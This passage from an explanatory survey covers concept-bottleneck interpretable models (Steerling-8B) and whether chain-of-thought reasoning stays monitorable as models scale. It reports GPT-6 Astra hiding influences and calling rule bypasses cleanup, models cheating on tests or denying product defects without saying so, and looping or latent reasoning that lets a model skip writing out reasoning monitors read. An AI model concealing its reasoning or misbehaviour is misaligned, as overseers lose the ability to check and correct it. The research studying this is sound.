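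| Residual | (0.4, 1.0) | −0.2 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.0 |

Law accounts for most of the score of 4.0. The contributions add up exactly to that score, but they would do so whatever the concepts were. If someone replaced the direction for law with random numbers, the residual would change to keep the total at (3, 2).

For the same reason, removing the module from the finished model would not change the h that the output weights receive. The concepts describe the hidden state without restricting it. The description is more useful when the residual is small and the names are accurate.

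Training therefore rewards both. One extra term in the loss compares the known concepts with the labels. Since each label applies to a whole chunk, the model combines its estimates for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(chunk) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)...

With estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three tokens, this gives about 93%. Another term trains the discovered concepts to account for what the known ones miss, and a third penalizes overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly drops some of the residual and often replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels. Both steps make the output depend more on concepts that match their names.

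A contributor to *Steerling-8B*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that this kind of training could make a model look interpretable without the named concepts affecting its decisions. The objection is partly right. The concept directions do enter the score, and changing one changes the score by a known amount. But when nobody intervenes, a concept that the module detects wrongly doesn't change the output, because the residual compensates for the error.

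The module also explains only the last step. It can show that the concept "law" raised the score of "judge", but not how 32 layers of attention and MLPs identified the passage as being about law. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable.

Steerling also comes with two other kinds of explanation. One retrieves training passages that resemble an output, though this doesn't show that those passages caused it. The other estimates how much each word in the prompt mattered, which is partly why Steerling is a diffusion language model. Such a model is trained to fill in tokens that have been replaced with a blank, called a mask, and Steerling writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Because it has learned to handle masks, researchers can use them as a baseline to compare real words with. An ordinary language model never sees masks in training and may react to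 them in arbitrary ways.

### What a strict bottleneck costs

Madsen and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the residual. Without it, every part of the prediction has to pass through a concept. That version had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations on which guessing scores 25%, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual.

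They kept the residual, choosing capability over interpretability, partly because they did not know how much capability a larger model would lose without it. Their scaling results therefore apply only to models with the residual. Nobody has measured whether the loss from removing it stays fixed as models grow.

The company first described something close to the strict version. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) wrote that interpretability behaves like a "fixed tax". Their formula for the hidden state includes known and discovered concepts but no residual. They trained autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models at three sizes each, with and without the module. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same either way, and the fitted lines for loss against compute were almost parallel.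 These results are hard to reconcile with the later test, in which removing the residual did lasting damage.

*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off* (2024) describes another strict design, a language model that had to use human-defined features in a way that a regulator could check. Its classification performance fell by 7.34%. People who used it still worked faster and had more appropriate confidence than people with no AI help. This comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary, more accurate model would have helped them more.

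Some researchers have built models with readable steps that don't use named concepts. Backpack language models (Hewitt and others, 2023) give each token a set of "sense vectors" that people can inspect. PRISM (Ley and others, 2026) makes each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Others built concept-bottleneck language models in 2025, using concepts that ChatGPT listed for specific tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. According to Madsen and colleagues, earlier designs of this general kind were all much smaller than Steerling and had far fewer concepts, which makes them weak evidence about scale.

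### The scaling study

Guide Labs offers Steerling to users through a product called Clarity, so it has a stake in the result, and it made all the measurements of Steerling reported here. But its scaling study is unusually thorough for a study of a safety design. Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the module, on the same data. The transformers ranged from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They compared the models at equal compute, including the module's compute, and found the best model size at each of four compute budgets.

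They then fitted a power law to the four lowest losses in each family. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows. The irreducible loss comes from a separate fit to all the models. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
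| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Only comparisons within a pair are meaningful, because researchers have to estimate a diffusion model's loss indirectly. The exponent for the plain diffusion models ranged from −0.039 to −0.071 depending on the estimation method.

Compute-optimal model size also grew faster with compute when the module was included. In the autoregressive models, the scaling exponent was 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) with the module and 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) without it. In the diffusion models, the module raised the exponent from 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) to 0.686. Madsen and colleagues call these shifts small. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the optimal autoregressive model would grow about 1.9 times as much with the module as without it.

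The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, or less than two orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget.

### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues found a steeper exponent with the module than without it in both pairs, and the intervals don't overlap. These results don't fit a fixed offset in compute, which would require equal exponents. Taken at face value, they imply that the module's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, and that large enough models with concepts would beat ordinary ones.

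Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. They attribute the steeper slope to the fixed size of the concept library, which heavily burdens a tiny model but only slightly burdens a large one.

| Transformer parameters | Module's share of all parameters |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% |
| 85 million | 55% |
| 400 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 5 billion | 5% |
| 8 billion (Steerling) | 4% |

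The smallest models with concepts do badly because most of their parameters are in the module. As the models get larger, the module takes up a smaller share of the parameters. This adds to the usual improvement from scale, so their loss falls unusually fast.

This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the penalty is fixed. If the library's burden shrinks over the range of the study, it could hide another penalty that grows, such as the effect of the extra training terms on the transformer. The results give no sign of a growing penalty up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, but they can't show that the penalty is constant or what happens beyond that point. A cleaner test would use a library that grew with the model, or start with transformers large enough for the module to be negligible.

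The fitted irreducible loss is 0.66 nats lower for the autoregressive family with the module, even though both autoregressive families predicted the same kind of text and adding a module can't make text more predictable. This suggests that the distortion in the small models is affecting the fit, which is another reason to treat the fit with caution.

Madsen and colleagues also used the small models to predict Steerling's loss, which was 2.72 nats. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61. A simple power law predicted 2.25, which was 0.47 too low, so the exponents in the table are a poor guide to what happens at Steerling's scale. An error of 0.11 nats is good for such a long extrapolation, but lowering the loss by that much would take about 1.8 times as much compute, even by the simplest conversion, which ignores irreducible loss. Part of the error may come from differences in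 training data and schedule.

The amount of compute the module uses is easier to work out. By the researchers' formula, the module takes about two thirds of the arithmetic in the 10-million-parameter model and 3% in Steerling. With a loss exponent of 0.06, giving up 3% of compute raises loss by about 0.2%. This estimate covers only the extra arithmetic. To measure the full effect on loss at this size, Guide Labs would need to train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module, and it has not reported one.

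Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share to fall below 1% in frontier models, assuming the library stays the same size. But they also hope to expand it to millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of numbers, each as long as the hidden state, so a million of them would add about 8 billion parameters to a model of Steerling's width. That would double the model's size, unless they compressed the known concepts as they already compress the discovered ones.

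### Does the readable step improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties of the module. Detection loss compares the concepts the module finds with the labels. Separation loss measures how much information the known and discovered parts share. Concept contribution is the share of a score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. Agreement with labels is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly fit the concept's name.

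All four improved with compute in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models, but they also depended on how the compute was divided between parameters and training text. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that detection and separation improve mainly with parameters, while agreement with labels improves mainly with training text. Therefore, no single split is best for all four. The table also shows the values for Steerling after each stage of its training, including mid-training, a shorter run of 150 billion tokens that followed pretraining.

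| Property | Improves mainly with | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection loss (lower is better) | Parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Separation loss (lower is better) | Parameters | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Both | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Agreement with labels (higher is better) | Training text | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

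These results are evidence that a developer who trains for certain kinds of structure can get more of it from a larger model. Guide Labs presents them as contrary to the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, but they don't contradict that expectation for ordinary models, which nobody trains to have these properties. How much the results matter depends on what the four numbers measure.

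Detection loss is close to zero mainly because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. In tests of the labelling model, a chunk had about eight labels out of 33,732. A forecaster who gave every concept a chance of about 1 in 4,000, without reading the text, would have a loss of roughly 0.0023. Steerling's rounded figure of 0.002 is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes concepts well. Ismail and colleagues had used a more informative measure, which checks whether the module ranks present concepts above absent ones. By that measure, detection stayed flat as models grew.

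Concept contribution can also mislead. In announcing Steerling-8B, Guide Labs reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which have no labels in the training text, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could interpret. The measure also counts contributions by size, regardless of sign. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concepts cancel out and the residual determines the score, yet the concepts count for 10/11 of the contribution, or 91%.

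Separation may improve with size because a larger hidden state has more room, as Guide Labs suggests. Steerling's 33,732 concept directions have to overlap because they share 4,096 dimensions, although Madsen and colleagues say that the module avoids superposition by giving each concept its own direction. By the bound that Liu and colleagues used, at least one pair must overlap by at least 1.5% in Steerling and 5.6% in the smallest model, which has a width of 320. Widening the model while keeping the library fixed therefore makes separation easier. If larger models need larger libraries because they know more, some of the improvement could disappear.

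Separation was also the least predictable property. A formula based on compute alone predicted a separation loss of 2.16 for Steerling, and one based on parameters and tokens predicted 0.62. The actual loss after mid-training was 1.55, which is lower, and so better, than the first prediction but about two and a half times the second.

The loss caused no problems for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two gradual changes that happened at the same time. Training hid more of the text and substituted the correct labels less often, so the known and discovered concepts began to encode the same things. Their small trial runs had shown no sign of this. A revised penalty helped during mid-training, but during instruction tuning the loss rose above its level at the end of pretraining. Their only explanation for this later increase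 is a hypothesis that concepts appear differently in conversations than in ordinary documents.

Some of the interpretability came with no visible effect on capability. In the trial runs, substituting the correct labels half the time throughout training, rather than phasing out the substitution, raised agreement with labels from about 2.6 to 3.7.

### Benchmarks

Steerling's average score on seven benchmarks is about 10% below that of six open models of similar size, which Madsen and colleagues say used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The second column shows scores after each model had learned to follow instructions, on six benchmarks, some of which are not among the first seven.

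| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs points out that Steerling beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek on average despite using less compute. That lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which Steerling scores 44.4 and the other two score 13.1 and 17.4. Without GSM8K, both have a higher average than Steerling. Mid-training, which concentrated on mathematics and code, raised Steerling's GSM8K score from 14.0. After instruction tuning, the gap between Steerling and the average of the other models widens from about 10% to about 26%.

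These comparisons don't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training text, schedule and compute. LLaDA is the most similar model, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, but it was trained with at least twice the compute.

Some of Steerling's shortfall comes from training mistakes unrelated to its use of concepts. The pretraining schedule gradually increased the share of hidden text to around 80%, which left the model too little visible text to predict from, and its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained too little mathematics and code. Mid-training reversed much of the loss, raising MMLU by 17 points. A developer with more experience of this design might do better, so the benchmarks could just as easily overstate as understate how much the design hurts performance.

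### Does naming concepts give control?

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable, fine-grained control requires a model designed for it. Steerling's known concepts seem well suited to this because the model learns a direction for each one during training. With an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate a concept's direction from the activations after training. An operator adds a concept's direction to Steerling's hidden state in the later layers to get more of that concept, or subtracts it to get less.

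Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. They followed *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering with simpler ways of controlling a language model, such as prompting and fine-tuning. Steerling wrote passages of 128 tokens, and another language model rated each from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

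2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

This penalizes a method that does well on one and badly on the other. The prompting condition puts the concept's name and description before the text.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
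| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it damaged the writing so much that prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active in the module at any steering strength. The exact sum doesn't prevent these problems. It can be used to calculate how an edit to the final hidden state changes the next token's score, but not how well the model will write another 128 tokens after a change to its earlier layers.

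Madsen and colleagues concluded that steering failed because training had never included it. They therefore added four short phases to mid-training, using about 1% of its tokens. In these phases, the program injected a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept. They rewarded the module for recognizing the concept and the model for choosing words typical of it.

In a trial run, the extra training raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189 and changed each of five benchmark scores by less than two points. Having named concepts didn't automatically make the model steerable, but the researchers could add steerability, at least, by training for it, with almost no loss of capability.

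In the full mid-training run the score was 1.148, still slightly below prompting's 1.156. But the prompting score came from the weaker, pretrained model, and Madsen and colleagues report none after mid-training. Mid-training improved the model's general abilities, so it may also have improved its response to prompts. An instruction-tuned model, trained to do what a prompt asks, would be a harder test for steering. Guide Labs has released the model, so outsiders could run these comparisons. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an outside developer running the model on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer.

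## Does written reasoning stay readable as models and training grow?

Sparse circuits and named concepts both require someone to read a model's internal activations. Reasoning models also produce a chain of thought, which is easier to read because they write out their working in ordinary language before they answer. Developers adopted this method because it makes models better at hard problems, so they gained the safety benefit of a readable record without giving up capability. That benefit may not last, because larger models and some new architectures can do more of the work before they write anything.

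### Why long computations pass through text

A transformer produces each token by passing activations through its layers in order. Each layer can use what the layer below computed at the current and earlier positions, but information from the last layer can return to the first only after the model has picked a token and taken it in as new input. If each step of a computation depends on the one before, the number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can take without writing a token.

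Counting one layer as one step, the limit is

serial steps = layers × passes through the layers × tokens written

An ordinary model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes. A model with 60 layers can take at most 60 dependent steps per token, so it needs at least 100 tokens for a calculation of 6,000 dependent steps. In practice it probably needs many more, since few calculations make good use of every layer.

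An overseer can therefore expect long, difficult plans to leave traces in the text. But a model can finish easy tasks without writing out its reasoning, and the steps it does write may not be the ones that mattered.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a second reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal its plans. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without judging the reasoning, so a model isn't penalized for writing down a plan to cheat, and it benefits from writing whatever helps it reach a rewarded answer. If developers penalized bad plans in the text, they might only teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

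OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and it may see the chain of thought, the model's actions or both. Investigators have already relied on such records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, said that a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'*

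### How size and looping loosen the limit

Ordinary scaling already lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. Larger models usually have more layers, so they can take more steps per token. They are also wider and store more knowledge, so they may recall an answer that a smaller model would have to work out. For this reason, OpenAI expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability. But it also saw a reason to expect the opposite, since small models may be worse at using written reasoning.

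Some architectures raise the number of steps per token more directly. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the start of the same block, and the model runs the block several times before it writes each token. Looping 60 layers four times gives 240 steps per token instead of 60. The 6,000-step calculation then needs only 25 tokens instead of 100, so the model no longer needs to write three quarters of the text that an overseer could have read.

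Looping is attractive because it can save memory and computing power. The looped model has the depth of a 240-layer model but stores only a quarter as many weights, so it takes less memory. It does as much arithmetic per token as the 240-layer model, because it uses every weight four times. It saves arithmetic overall if it can write much less, or if looping lets a small model match a larger one. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the method can considerably reduce the computing power each prompt needs, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. The idea dates back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) discusses recent research on it in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

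Other latent-reasoning designs, which reason in activations instead of text, do part of the work without producing tokens. The model feeds the activations from its last layer back in as its next input, where an ordinary model would feed in the token it had just written. These activations can carry far more information than a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold over 65,000 bits. The cycle can also repeat any number of times without producing text, whereas a model that loops a fixed number of times must still write something if the calculation is long enough.

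### OpenAI's measurements of size and training

In its December 2025 study, OpenAI tested how far real models follow this reasoning. It built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. The monitor has to tell which route the model took.
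- Outcome tests use a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

score = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A monitor scores 0.72 if it flags 90% of the cases where a model used a hint and clears 80% of the cases where it didn't. It scores 0 if it flags everything, and about 0.25 if it flags half the cases at random.

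In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, with weak spots. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user.

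More reinforcement learning could make written reasoning harder to monitor in several ways. Developers may limit the length of the reasoning to save money, which rewards saying less. A model may also get better rewards by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end badly, even if nobody grades the text. Or the wording may drift. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. But two runs are a small sample, and a level overall score can hide a decline on particular tasks. OpenAI also says that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

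The experiment on model size is more relevant to scaling. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, with the larger models both deeper and wider. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. It could then compare the monitorability of large and small models that scored equally well on standard tests.

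A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computation to produce an answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 2,000 tokens to solve a problem. At two operations per parameter per token, it uses 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If a model with 25 billion parameters needs 16,000 tokens to do equally well, it uses 8 × 10¹⁴, twice as much, which is a 100% tax in Leike's terms. The user also waits twice as long, even if the small model writes each token four times as fast, because it writes eight times as many tokens. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

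OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer willing to spend the extra computation could instead let the large model reason for longer, which would make it somewhat more capable. Choosing the small model gives up that gain, which OpenAI describes as small, in return for much better monitorability.

The result is evidence for a conflict between monitorability and one form of scaling. Adding parameters lets a model reach the same score with less writing, which gives a monitor less information. But the experiment can't show how steep the trade-off is. OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model was well off the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also covered the same fields as the training. On unfamiliar tasks, a small model might fall further behind, which would make the trade-off steeper.

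Follow-up questions may give monitors more text to read while using less compute. OpenAI asked a model a question after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. Monitorability improved, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the improvement came from reading the model's reasoning about the question rather than its direct reply. An operator can limit the extra compute by asking only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

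### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the accompanying report on safety tests, acknowledges a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

The card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on the tests from the December study and a few newer ones. A monitor that saw only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did a monitor that saw everything. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra, but OpenAI traces some of that improvement to quirks in the tests.

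Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its chains of thought are substantially shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. This fits the December finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because Astra was still harder to monitor in two other environments where it wrote as much as Sol. One of them adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers on average, but its reasoning seemed to argue for each answer independently, so a reader could not see the influence. On some coding tasks, Astra described a way around a rule as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol said more openly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this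 wording proof of deliberate concealment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before release, measuring how hard a competition mathematics problem the model could solve without written reasoning. The time horizon in the table is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves in 50% of attempts. The other two rows measure controllability, the share of cases in which a model obeys an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. High controllability is bad for oversight because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave things out of it.

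| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

The time horizon, which rose almost ninefold between the two models, is the most direct evidence that a model can now do silently what earlier ones had to write down. AISI had little time for its tests, and it warns that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. It also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models. People could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

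Astra avoided detection more often than Sol when instructed to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide its reasoning on tasks it can't do without writing that reasoning out. The argument from serial steps therefore still seems to hold for hard enough tasks, though fewer tasks are now hard enough.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports an improvement in behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model can become both better behaved and harder to check, but a low rate of detected misbehaviour is less reassuring when detection is getting worse. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was similarly cautious for a different reason. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high effort setting, Astra stated in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for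 the older GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore thought that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not strong evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere. Apollo could measure how often Astra mentioned being tested only because Astra's reasoning was still readable enough.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Two days before the release, The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn says the method applies to part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused, but Gizmodo notes that he did not deny that the company had used it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the report and says it did not intend Astra to write down less of its reasoning.

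OpenAI's statements suggest some change in architecture. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that they used some. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture later. In the system card, OpenAI refers to "any architectural changes" without saying what they were.

Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article with an introduction about the dispute, quotes Pachocki as putting the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If Pachocki is right, Astra may still be looped, because running layers four times doesn't necessarily make a model four times as deep as earlier ones. A model that runs 30 layers four times has a depth of 120, only twice that of an ordinary 60-layer model.

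Both accounts can therefore be largely true, and the dispute is about what caused the decline. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the change in controllability, which is the ability to shape the reasoning on request. That claim doesn't cover the rest of the decline in monitorability. The company found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, but it doesn't say what raised that ability. Extra depth is an obvious candidate, but doubling the depth seems too small a change to explain a ninefold longer time horizon. That comparison is loose, though, because serial steps and minutes of human work are very different units.

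Raschka thinks the decline comes from growing capability, not looping. In the article that Wallstreetcn translated, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less rough work. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in Sol's family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to growing capability but said he was "deeply worried" about losing this kind of monitoring.

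This explanation fits most of the evidence, including the shorter texts and the December experiment, in which larger models of ordinary design needed less writing to reach a given score. It fits the health questions less well, since the text there was long enough but left out the real influence. Training the same model with and without looping and comparing how monitorable the two versions are would separate the causes. OpenAI doesn't say what comparison its confidence is based on.

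What a developer must give up to keep reasoning readable depends on the cause of the problem. If looping is the cause, a developer can avoid it and forgo the efficiency gains. If capability is the cause, ordinary scaling will keep eroding monitorability, and restoring it will require either paying to run smaller models that reason longer or finding a way to train for it. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might adopt looping and take it much further.

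The dispute continued into October. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes an architectural change that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before each token of reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers who had raised concerns about whether models could conceal their reasoning. OpenAI said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account. None of this establishes what made Astra harder to monitor.

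### Training readability back in

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried to restore monitorability after training had damaged it (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, October 2026). They argue that a chain of thought is like any other representation in a neural network, except that it is in words. Training shapes it to help produce a good answer, and any information it gives a monitor is a by-product. If so, developers could train for monitorability directly.

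To keep reasoning readable, Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about the output that follows it, without using a monitor in training. The more obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor reads its reasoning correctly, but earlier attempts at this gave small and inconsistent gains. That method also requires knowing in advance what the monitor should detect, and it shows the model which monitor to satisfy.

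For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z, each followed by an output o. The reward for one pair is

reward = (1 / length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, z′) over all the sampled z′)]

Suppose the output is the single token "B", and the model has written four chains of thought. The probability of "B" is 0.8 after the chain that led to it, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average over all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "B" were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the answer.

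The training has two safeguards. It concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the texts, so the model can't improve its average just by making clear reasoning clearer. It also uses a penalty to limit how much the outputs that follow a given text can change. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words stood for particular answers.

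The first test used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which the researchers had trained to write less. Such training is a common way to save money, and this test was the closest of theirs to what happened with Astra. A language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the training to write less had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The table shows how much of that loss the new training reversed and how much of the reduction in length remained.

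| Test | Monitorability loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Anwar and colleagues summarize their results as recovering "most or all of the lost monitorability". That overstates the results of this test, in which the model recovered less than half of the loss on two of the three sets. On the third, the science questions, it recovered more than half while giving up only a fifth of the savings. The model had to write more, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME held steady or improved. After allowing for length, the training did not make the model meaningfully better at controlling the form of its reasoning.

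The other two tests started with models that had learned to conceal misbehaviour. One was a seven-billion-parameter model that cheated on programming tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. After the new training, the share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and a monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, with few false alarms. The other was a customer-service model that denied defects in a product. Its rate of denial fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining cases, up from 39.5%.

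In both cases the training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. The change in behavior is welcome, but it makes it harder to tell whether the reasoning became more readable. Anwar and colleagues found that the programming model improved mainly by switching to reasoning that already led it to correct code. It cheated less often, but became only somewhat more likely to admit it when it did cheat.

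The method also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors got better at predicting from the reasoning whether a response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) rose by 3 to 11 points. A probe on the model's activations also improved, by 3 to 9 points, so the benefit extended beyond the written reasoning.

These gains often came with longer reasoning, a monitorability tax in the form of extra tokens. With the looser of two settings, the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B went from about 71 sentences to 115 on the science questions. Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the text mattered to the answer by measuring how much adding each passage changed the probability of the final answer. The share of texts with at least one passage that mattered rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

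This last result is relevant to whether the method would help with a model like Astra. The reward measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, so a model could score well by stating its answer early without giving reasons. Training could probably get a model to write more on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But if the model doesn't need the text to reach its answer, nothing ensures that the text reflects how it did so.

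The evidence so far also comes from controlled experiments on open models. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes further experiments with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation on three models of 4 to 24 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B is the largest model either team trained to be easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, whether they would survive later training, and whether they are compatible with concise reasoning.

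## Does safety training after pretraining cost capability, and does the cost change with size?

Anwar and colleagues had to check that training a model to write more readable reasoning did not make its answers worse. Ordinary safety training could also make a model's answers worse.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. RLHF trains a second model on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they would prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the first model for answers that the second one scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less computing power because it trains the first model on the comparisons without the second model.

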